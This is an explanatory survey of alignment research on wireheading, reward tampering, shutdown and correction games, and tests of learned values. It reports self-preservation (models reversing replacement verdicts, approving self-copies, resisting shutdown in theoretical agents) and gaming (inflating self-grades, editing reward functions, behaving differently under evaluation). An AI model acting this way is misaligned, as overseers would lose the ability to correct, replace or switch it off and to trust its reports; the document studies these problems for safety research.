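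In his example, someone presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. This training strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, which were about trash. Later the robot may work out that the button changes how it thinks. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. That result is bad by its present aims, so it leaves the button alone. Hibbard reasons the same way about methamphetamine.

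One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so they may come to want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot always works in a room with blue walls, nobody expects it to care about blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people want many other things more.

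Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, because it is defined to maximise reward. He also recommends keeping the button away from a system until the system can predict how pressing it would affect the system itself, since an accidental press early in training could start a habit. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The answer depends partly on the algorithm. A system that predicts its future reward and searches for the plan with the highest prediction does aim at reward, at least while it plans that way.

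Turner's argument gives reason to think that training is less likely to produce the agents Cohen and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken about those agents. Language models weaken his case somewhat. They learn from text about rewards, and about AI systems that seek them, before they are trained with rewards, so that later training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then.

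### Letting a language model grade itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control over their reward. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by how much of its wording matched a reference summary.

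Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the first, its reward was its true score on the task. In the second, it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade it gave itself was its reward. Africa and Ting prove that an agent that maximises reward should always choose a guaranteed reward of 1 over honest work that earns less. If honest work earns at most 0.2, cheating earns at least 0.8 more.

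When Llama's reward for summaries depended on the grades it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from the true score, both were about 0.20. Of the three tasks, summaries had the largest gap between the models' own grades and their true scores, at about 0.92, while the gap for film reviews was only about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 percent of the answers right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades while also learning the task.

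Models whose grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, though they hardly overrated themselves on the other tasks. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. Some of the 0.55 may come from measuring quality by word overlap, because even a good summary can share few words with the reference.

This is wireheading by Armstrong's definition, because the grade is a narrow channel that should measure the quality of an answer and no longer does. The result is weaker evidence that the models aimed at reward. Africa and Ting used one of the methods that Turner's argument covers. It makes a model more likely to repeat whatever text earned a high reward, so a model could learn to write a high grade after every answer without representing the grade as its reward. To test whether the trained model aims at reward, an experimenter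 would have to offer it a new way of getting reward without doing the task.

An earlier Anthropic experiment came closer to such a test. Researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Language models write code that just returns the exact answers a test checks for much more often than they edit their reward function. This resembles the small domes around the barometers, because the test still runs correctly but its result no longer shows whether the program works. Yet the model leaves both the test and the reward function alone, so others would call this exploiting a weak test.

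Africa and Ting conclude that keeping a model's grades out of its reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate them, at least for models of this size. They warn that this may not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades because it understands that people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

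## When the learning system tries to keep itself running

A model that inflates its grades so that people keep using it is protecting its own operation as well as its score. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this. A machine's reason to keep running could come from its task, from the aim of protecting its utility function, or from the human writing it was trained on.

### Three reasons to stay on

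A machine usually can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, so an agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to keep people away from the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the standard argument for expecting machines to protect themselves.

The argument needs more assumptions than it seems to. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on can serve one while harming another. A learner that values fetching the coffee at 1 and stopping on request at 5 will stop when asked. To predict that a machine will resist shutdown, we have to know what else it values and how strongly. This is especially true if its actions would lead to a catastrophe, which would frustrate many of the goals it might have.

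Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach a similar conclusion by counting reward functions. They assume that training settles what an agent does in familiar situations but does not constrain its rewards in unfamiliar ones. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down for good or move among nine states it can revisit indefinitely. For a patient enough agent, shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than each of the other nine. If every way of distributing the rewards among the ten states is equally likely, the chance that shutting down is best is at most one in ten.

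Thorstad objects that training does affect behaviour in new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one just because it has never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour an unfamiliar one. The counting argument describes an agent that generalises nothing from its training, but current models generalise a good deal.

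The usual cure for wireheading is to have an agent judge every future by its present utility function, but this can also give the agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose a learner has wrongly concluded that a person wants bacon every morning, and scores each breakfast 1 with bacon and 0 without. It could rewrite its function to award itself 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. But it would then stop cooking, and a year without bacon scores 0 by its present function instead of 365, so it leaves the function alone. Now suppose the person tries to correct the mistake. The corrected learner would serve porridge, and a year of porridge also scores 0 by the present function. The learner would lose the same 365 points, so it has the same reason to prevent the correction as it has to avoid wireheading.

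Resisting correction easily turns into resisting shutdown. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that people can alter an agent while it is off. The learner loses no bacon if it is paused for an hour in the afternoon, but it could lose 365 points if an engineer uses that hour to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' agent avoided the user for the same reason in the grid with rocks and diamonds.

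Language models may also pick up self-preservation from people. They learn from a vast body of writing in which people and fictional robots plead for their lives. If a model responds to news of its deletion as one of those characters would, it may object even when it has no task to finish. If people often want to live without any further reason, as MacLean argues, a model that copies them doesn't need one either.

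| Why the machine resists | What might remove the reason |
|---|---|
| It can't finish its task once it is off | Another system that will finish the task, or a strong enough goal of stopping on request |
| People could change its utility function | A learner that treats corrections as evidence about what to value |
| It has learned to respond to shutdown as people respond to death | Different training text, or a different description of what the machine is |

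### When death counts as zero

A designer can unknowingly make a choice that affects how strongly an agent avoids its own end. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, the idealised agent that Ring and Orseau also used. AIXI predicts its next observation by combining many computer programs, some of which stop without producing a prediction. The probabilities it gives to all possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning it will observe nothing more and take no more actions.

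They prove that such an agent makes the same choices as one that expects a reward of 0 at every step after death. Nobody has to program this zero, because a future that doesn't happen adds nothing to the total reward.

Suppose an agent can either work for ten steps, earning 0.6 each time, or take an action that kills it at once.

| Rewards | Value of working | Value of dying |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
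| Lowered by 1 per step, with death still at 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Lowered by 1 per step, including after death | −4 | −10 |

Lowering every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change what the agent prefers, because every option loses equally, as in the last row. But in the middle row death still scores zero while the other rewards fall, so the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows how its world works will avoid certain death if rewards can't be negative and it can still earn something. If all rewards are negative, they prove that it will take the first action that is sure to kill it. Hibbard gives people who have died a fixed score of 0, so his results depend in the same way on where the designer puts the zero.

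Martin and colleagues suggest that a designer could deliberately use negative rewards as a safeguard. The agent would end itself as soon as it became capable enough to find a way, so nobody would have to specify in advance what counts as too capable. But they admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, since it might not care what else it destroyed in the process, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to stop.

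An agent that has to learn about its world also gets misleading evidence about death, because it only observes the occasions when it survives. Suppose it starts out thinking a safe world is as likely as one with a 10 percent chance of killing it at each step. If it is still running after 20 steps, it will be about 89 percent sure that the world is safe. After 50 steps it will be more than 99 percent sure, even if the world is the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of dying from the actions it takes shrinks towards zero, though it can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

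These results describe an ideal agent, not a real machine, and equating the missing probability with the chance of death is open to dispute. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the two tend to match. They think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance, since a program that stops predicting may simply lack information about what comes next. On that interpretation, an agent with negative rewards would seek situations that its programs can't predict, which need not be fatal. But the arithmetic in the table applies to any system whose designer stops counting rewards at shutdown, not only to AIXI.

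### Letting the person veto

People usually have a reason for switching a machine off. Tuning rewards to make a learner indifferent to shutdown ignores this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game makes use of it. In the game, a learner is considering an action. It wants whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows how much the action is worth to them. The learner can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

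Suppose the learner thinks the action is worth 2 with a probability of 0.6 and −3 with a probability of 0.4. If the person never makes a mistake, they will let it go ahead only when the action is worth 2:

acting at once: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0

waiting: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Waiting is better because the person can veto the action if it is bad and allow it if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the learner thinks the action could be good or bad, even if the learner is nearly certain that it is good. The result depends on the learner treating the veto as information about the action's worth. If the switch were just as likely to trip when the action was good as when it was bad, as with a lightning strike, the learner would gain nothing by leaving it exposed.

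People do make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the person decides wrongly, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.4 × e × 3 = 1.2 − 2.4e

This is above 0 as long as e is below one half, so an uncertain learner will wait for anyone who does better than a coin toss. A confident learner is less patient. If it puts the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, acting at once is worth 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, and waiting is worth

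0.9 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.1 × e × 3 = 1.8 − 2.1e

Waiting is now better than acting only if the person's error rate, e, is less than one in seven, so the learner would act without asking a person who was wrong one time in five. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

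Whether the learner waits for a person's decision depends on the kind of mistakes the person makes as well as the number. Wängberg and colleagues extend the game to allow any beliefs about the action and different error rates for good and bad actions. With the confident learner's numbers, someone who wrongly stops one good action in five but never allows a bad one makes waiting worth 1.44, so the learner bypasses them. Someone who never stops a good action but allows half of the bad ones makes waiting worth 1.65, so the learner waits. The learner defers to the lax person rather than the cautious one because it is already fairly sure that the action is good.

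The result also depends on the human model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. But suppose the learner is about to take away someone's pleasure lever, and the person tells it to stop. The learner will obey if it attributes the order to a considered preference, but if it attributes the order to a craving, it will give e a high value and may take the lever away anyway. So if the learner is wrong about what the person values, it may also be wrong about when they are entitled to switch it off.

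### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

The learner calculates the value of waiting from its own beliefs, which the designer may have got wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses several small games to show what happens when those beliefs are wrong. In the main game, an action is really worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person values, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has put a wrong sign in the reward function, so the learner counts the −50 as +54.

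The learner with the error considers only two possible values for the action, 2 and 54. Both are higher than the value of the safe alternative or of shutting down, so an order to stop can't change its choice. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5 percent of games. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the designer hard-codes the learner to obey a stop order, the person can get an average reward of 0.9. But if the faulty version of the learner finds a route that avoids the point where it could receive the order, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty version stop, but it makes the working version stop too, so neither does anything useful. The designer could instead give the learner exactly the reward it would have received by continuing.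 The learner then has no preference between the two outcomes, so even a tiny incidental benefit, such as reusing the parts of the off switch, makes it avoid the switch.

These games all put the error in the reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior, meaning wrong starting beliefs about what the person values, would cause the same trouble. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the action has a 0.4 probability of being bad and the person errs only once in 500 decisions. Waiting is then worth almost 1.2 and acting at once is worth 0. But if the learner's prior puts the probability of a bad outcome at 0.001, it will value acting at 1.995 and waiting at about 1.994, so it will act.

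Carey concludes that a stop order should work even if most of the learner's beliefs are wrong. He would rather rely on one small piece of code that people have verified than on a whole prior and reward function.

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a learner can refuse to defer even without a programming error. In his example, Rob is an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she is perfectly reliable, because she would refuse the one time in ten that the booking would be bad for her, avoiding an average loss of 5. The gain from asking is only 0.5, so Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2 percent of the time. Her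 answer could be wrong because she mishears the question, lies, or deceives herself.

Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. If Rob could hear her answer and then do as it liked, listening would never make it worse off. But suppose that 2 percent of her answers are misleading. After hearing "no", Rob would still think there was about a 15 percent chance that she would enjoy the hotel. Since the booking is worth 45 on average if she enjoys it and −5 if she doesn't, Rob would book whatever she said.

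A learner might even choose to avoid new information. The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the learner maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it, and designers may want that sort of caution.

Neth accepts that a learner with a reasonable prior should overrule a person who is probably wrong. But the game was supposed to protect people from designers who can't describe human preferences correctly, and writing a correct prior about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

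Another assumption is that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and shows that a machine may then have a reason to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a machine is about to delete some files and has seen that a backup exists, but can't tell the person. A rational person who doesn't know about the backup would stop it, so the machine does better by deleting the files without asking. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, doesn't always make the machine more likely to wait for the person's decision.

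Thorstad is more hopeful because a clear and urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something is wrong. His dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks, and a machine could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. This helps with learners that assign some probability to being badly mistaken about what people want, but not with Carey's faulty learner, because no request could lower its estimate of the action's value below 2.

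### No preference about how long to run

Another approach is to design an agent that allows shutdown even if it has learned the wrong values. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

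In Thornley's proposal, the short run and the long run remain incomparable, in Eckersley's sense, however much either improves. Making them equally good wouldn't be enough. If both had a utility of 10, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown if the long run gained one coin, or to seek shutdown if the short run did.

With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent acts as if it couldn't affect how long it will run. Suppose an agent collects 3 coins in a short run and 10 in a long one. If it does nothing, there is a 90 percent chance that people will shut it down early. It can spend one coin to block the switch, which reduces the chance to 10 percent. An ordinary agent compares

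leaving the switch alone: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7

blocking it: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3

and blocks the switch. Thornley's agent gives each length the same weight whatever it does. With a weight of one half for each, leaving the switch alone is worth 6.5 and blocking it is worth 5.5. Any other fixed weights would lead to the same choice, because blocking costs a coin in both runs.

Whether the coins are good for anyone doesn't matter here, because the agent would let people switch it off even if it only wanted paperclips. Thornley therefore presents the proposal as a third line of defence, for cases where designers have failed both to give an agent the right values and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Unlike those two aims, his condition doesn't require the agent to learn something complicated about what people want. But it guarantees that the agent won't give up something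 it values to change how long it runs, so it offers less assurance when the agent can block the switch without giving anything up.

To train such an agent, designers give it a smaller reward each time it repeats a run of the same length, and hide its earlier choices from it. Since it can't alternate between lengths, it learns to choose at random. Thornley and his co-authors found that this works for simple agents in small simulated worlds. A critic might worry that the agent's gaps in preference would let someone lead it through trades that left it worse off, and that the agent would fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and keeping to it.

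Thorstad's main objection is to how much Thornley's training makes an agent give up. He describes a grid where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button, because the longer run lets it collect two coins. An agent with Thornley's training takes the short run half the time, and would still do so if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Its designers can report that it is almost perfectly useful only because they compare its result with the best possible one for whichever length it chose. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that not paying tax would leave them richer whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying affects whether they go to jail.

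Having no preference about the length of its runs could be a serious problem for a learner that looks after someone. If running out of power counts as the end of a run, the learner has no reason to charge its battery, even if a patient will need its help in the morning. The designer would have to distinguish endings that people choose from endings that nobody wants.

### Drive, role-play or caution

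The agents discussed so far have explicit utility functions. Language models don't, so researchers have to infer from the models' answers whether they favour their own survival. Some models have acted to avoid shutdown in experiments, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions have sometimes stopped this completely.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give inconsistent recommendations instead of asking them whether they want to survive, since training can teach a model to say no. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each of which gives the scores of an older and a newer AI system on three to five standard tests. The newer system's average score is higher by up to five percentage points. A model considers each scenario twice, once as the older system, which is in use and faces replacement,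 and once as the newer system proposed to replace it. If it recommends keeping the older system in the first role and installing the newer one in the second, it has reversed its recommendation on the same evidence.

Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning. More capable models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3 percent, while the less capable GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3 percent. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures don't describe the best current models.

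One innocent explanation is caution. Replacing a working system has costs, and models in the role of the system in use often mentioned them. To test this, Migliarini and colleagues also had models compare the two systems as an outsider with no stake in the result. When the difference in scores was small, the outsider often kept the old system too. When it was larger, the outsider switched, but many models in the role of the system in use still refused. Across the scenarios as a whole, answers given in the replacement's role usually matched the outsider's. In the most biased models, answers given in the role of the system in use matched the outsider's only weakly or tended to go the other way.

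Caution can therefore explain some of the refusals, but not the reversals, because the cost of switching is the same in both roles. When the difference was small, the would-be replacement was the one that departed from the outsider's view, dismissing costs that the outsider took seriously. A system that isn't yet running has no operation to preserve, so this looks more like arguing for whichever side it has been given.

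Other results also suggest role-play. One Qwen model's rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 percent when it was instructed to accept replacement, and to 67.9 percent when the new system was described as a fine-tuned version of the old. Calling the other system a competitor raised the rate to 81.4 percent. More reasoning before answering usually lowered the rates. But a version of the model that reasons at length also became more consistent when told this was an evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from the model predicting which answers the examiners want.

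Migliarini and colleagues see the remaining 32.1 percent as a sign of something more robust than a failure to follow instructions. They also found reversals when the old system was a known security risk, more likely to write malicious code. Of the six models tested this way, three reversed themselves less often than before and three more often. But they acknowledge that their measure records choices, not motives. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. In a separate test with published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including weaker ones.

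If the models are playing a role, changing their idea of who they are should change what they protect. Hao and Ho tested this on five openly available models in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026). They trained copies of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that explained what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the process now running. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The models then had to approve or reject proposals to end one thing while leaving everything else unchanged. They also had to decide whether another system could take over when people shut them down and deleted their weights.

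| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end that thing, in percentage points | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 52 | 11% | 5% |
| The family of models | 27 | 74% | 28% |
| The goal | 8 | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 24 | 84% | 13% |
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% |

A model that identified with its weights refused to let anyone delete them, but usually accepted deletion when an identical copy would carry on. In 14 of the 20 comparisons that involved something the models did not identify with, they objected less than before, whereas a general drive to survive should have made them more protective of everything. The training never taught the models to resist anything, so they presumably already associated "this would end me" with refusing, and may have learned that from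 human writing.

The training affected more than whether the models defended themselves. Models that identified with something copyable approved making an extra copy of themselves 42 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent before training, even though the copy served no purpose. When deciding how to train a more capable successor, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 percent of cases. The untrained models did so in 4 percent of cases and otherwise had the successor follow the operator. But the models were choosing between fixed options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

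Training a model on reasons for self-preservation may spread the behaviour further than training it on bare examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on answers that argued for its continued operation, then tested it in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. It defended itself most strongly when the training answers gave explicit first-person reasons, such as the loss of its unfinished work. In one conversation, a university help desk was moving its accounts to a new system, and a member of staff repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that the university keep it available during the move, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. The weaker training answers also argued for continued operation, but on practical grounds, so the comparison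 shows only the effect of making the reasons more personal.

The evidence from these three studies fits role-play better than a general drive to keep running, with caution explaining some refusals of small upgrades. None tested whether a model would sacrifice a trained goal to keep running, which would be better evidence of a drive. But role-play is still a problem for someone who wants to switch a learner off if the learner controls the switch and is playing a character who doesn't want to die.

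## Signs that a learned utility has gone wrong, and how to test for them

If people can't count on switching a learner off, they need to find the mistakes in its utility function before it acts on them. To do that, they need something to check the function against.

### What would count as a mistake

Armstrong points out that his own method makes it hard to say by what standard a learned utility could be wrong, because he defines that utility as the synthesis of everything the person prefers. Suppose the learner concludes that someone should have 30 extra years of life, and the person objects. If the objection expresses one of their preferences, the learner should have counted it already, and if it doesn't, it is unclear why it should matter.

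He answers that some considerations no longer serve their purpose when a designer turns them into weighted wishes. One is the fear of a "siren world", a future that looks wonderful on inspection but is terrible underneath. A designer could enter this fear as one wish among others, but a siren world is full of attractive features, which could together outweigh it. Another is the argument that inconsistent preferences do people little harm. If the argument is sound, the learner can safely follow a person's preferences in finer detail, but adding up wishes can't show whether it is sound.

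Armstrong therefore suggests a "last judge", who checks the finished function against a few such considerations before a system acts on it. He thinks this makes most sense when an error would do more harm than perfection would do good. The judge should intervene sparingly, since any consideration that can go into the sum belongs there. Designers can also run the synthesis in toy worlds and see whether the results surprise them.

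The judge has to separate faults in the learned function from faults in the person. Armstrong's method filters out false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the learner records the wishes for happiness and respect and steers them away from the date. But if the person is cruel, an accurate function will reflect that cruelty, and a judge who rejects it for that reason is applying the judge's own values.

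One reader of Armstrong's proposal went further, arguing that people are clusters of atoms that have preferences only under a particular description. On this view, once the designer has chosen a human model and a procedure for learning from it, the learner has no "actual preferences" to check itself against, and the best it can do is model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that this is one reason he talks about synthesising a utility function instead of learning one.

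Even so, almost everyone would agree that some results are failures. Armstrong's example is a system that ends all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes hurts. He expects a very intelligent system to recognise any failure that people would recognise. Another reader objected that the system's intelligence can't guarantee that the definition it works from is right, and Armstrong replied that intelligence helps the system approximate that definition. Testers themselves therefore have to look for failures in the definition.

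### Seven signs

One test uses an imaginary button that rewrites people's brains. Suppose a learner flags the nines in photographs of handwritten digits, and people's corrections update its utility function. Without the button, people would approve 90 of its next 100 choices. If the learner pressed it, they would approve all 100. A learner that scores itself by the approval it will receive gains 10 by pressing, so its design is faulty, even though flagging nines is harmless. A learner that scores itself by the approval people would have given without the button gets 90 either way, so it gains nothing by pressing it.

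The tester only needs the score that the learner would give to pressing the button, so the button doesn't have to be built. A positive score can be correct. For example, a person with depression may ask for a treatment that works by changing their brain, and a good learner should give that treatment a positive score. The tester has to find out whether the score rises because the person gets a life they already wanted or because they now accept less.

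The table sets out this sign and six others.

| Sign | Faulty assumption | Test question | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting people's brains raises the score | Approval counts however the learner obtains it | Would the button still add anything if people kept their present standards? | The person has asked for a treatment that changes the brain |
| Better prediction of people leads to actions they would reject beforehand | People value whatever they end up pursuing | As predictions improve, does the person refuse more of the learner's plans in advance? | The person would agree if they knew the same facts |
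| A small change of wording or weight flips the verdict | The answers and weights are exact | Does the verdict survive a rewording, or a shift of two percentage points in a weight? | The options are about equally good, or the new wording changes the meaning |
| One wish disappears, as when the learner forbids all pain relief or all risk, or prolongs life against a settled wish | One concern outranks everything else | Would any gain to the other wishes justify a small exception? | The person really does hold an absolute rule |
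| A dissatisfied person's death raises the score | People stop counting when they die | What happens to the score if the least satisfied person dies and nothing else changes? | The person is dying and has asked to stop treatment |
| The score rises while the measuring device is broken | The reading itself is what matters | Would the plan lose its value if somebody repaired the device? | Other evidence shows a real improvement |
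| The verdict on a replacement depends on which system would go | The learner's own operation is valuable in itself | Does the verdict stay the same when the two systems swap places? | The system in use knows something useful that its rival doesn't |

The second sign revealed the problem with the heroin learner, which left the person alone until it could predict them exactly. The third sign appeared when lowering one weight from 0.51 to 0.49 reduced the number of extra years from 30 to zero.

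A designer worried about wireheading can easily produce the fourth sign by forbidding the learner to act directly on anyone's feelings. Without a limit, that rule also forbids morphine for a dying patient and anaesthetics for surgery. The tester can offer the learner larger and larger benefits for allowing one dose. If it refuses every offer, a wish has probably dropped out of the learned utility. But a patient who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds may also turn down every offer, and the learner should not soften that patient's rule.

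A third opinion helps when testing for the last sign. For example, Migliarini and colleagues compared an outsider's verdict with the answers given in each role.

A learner can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a learner that never tampers with its sensors may still raise its score through a noisy neighbour's death.

### A driving test for values

Testing a system in every situation is impossible, so Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short test, like a driving test, that could be given to any system. They call a system aligned if, in every situation, its behaviour is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best possible, as measured by the person's reward function. If ε is 0, everything the system might do has to be optimal.

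A system can have a different reward function from the person's and still choose correctly. In the breakfast formula U = aB + bS, a person with a = 2 and b = 3 does best to abstain from bacon. So does a learner with a = 1 and b = 40, and we can verify this by asking only whether it prefers slimness to bacon. The preference must be strict, because a learner with both weights at 0 would assign equal utility to abstaining and eating bacon, and might serve bacon every day.

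With more features, each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives a condition

w · (f(best) − f(worse)) > 0

where w is the learner's list of weights and f lists how much of each feature will follow from an action. Many of these conditions repeat one another, so the tester can drop most of them. In one example, a robot crosses an island to reach a green square worth 50. Each white square on the way costs 1 and each blue square costs 50. Two questions are enough: whether the robot would rather reach the green square than visit more white ones, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones.

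This works because of two strong assumptions. The robot must always choose the best action according to some reward function, and its reward function and the person's must both be weighted sums of the same features. A few answers then determine what the robot will do everywhere else.

Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch what the robot does, because a robot that acts partly at random may choose well in one situation and later choose badly in the same one. Brown and colleagues tried three methods of picking the situations to watch. The one that needed the fewest observations wrongly passed more robots than a method that followed the robot along informative routes.

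Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from comparisons between pairs of car journeys in a driving simulator. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every system correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real human preferences was 72 percent accurate.

They also prove that two questions can verify a rational system across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward function. But the tester must be able to construct any environment and learn everything the system would do in it.

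The assumption that the learner and the person share the same features may be the hardest to meet in value learning. If a learner has no feature for being free of a craving, questions about its other features won't reveal the gap. Brown and colleagues answer that a neural network can supply very complex features, that robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person does, and that an approximate test is still useful. They also treat the person's reward function as the truth, but Armstrong says we don't have that standard.

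*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, without such assumptions, tests cannot distinguish between two systems that behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. This is a particular danger with a system that can detect signs of a test and change its behavior in response.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

A language model has no written utility function for a tester to question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover one from the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had the models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders, to allow for a habit of picking the first or second option. Then they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread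 σ, chosen to fit

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models' answers matched their highest-rated outcome more than 60 percent of the time.

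Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of lives saved and calculated from the fitted values that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, though this does not show that they would resist such a change. If these results describe what the models would do, they are serious signs of failure, and the last two bear directly on self-preservation.

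The ten-to-one figure is sensitive to how the question is worded. One reader pointed out that a model might treat the options as news. The news that an American has recovered from malaria also implies that an American caught it, which could mean an outbreak. The reader reran part of the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stating in each option who would live and who would die, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The paper's lead author replied that the question was meant to be about news, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. When models reasoned before answering, the exchange rates came much closer to one for one.

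Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when models estimate what a person wants, a task closer to value learning. They gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $260 for one hotel room and $380 for another, and the rooms cost $200 and $330. The first is then the better deal by $10. But if the model compares the two offers directly, its answer may be that the second could cost $15 more and still be as good as the first.

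None of the six models gave answers that a single utility function could fit completely. The best-fitting function was typically off by 19 to 45 percent of the price for hotels, and by 2 to 6 percent for flights and apartments. Changing the form of the question clearly reversed the preferred offer in 2.1 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent, so they can't tell which form is more faithful to the person.

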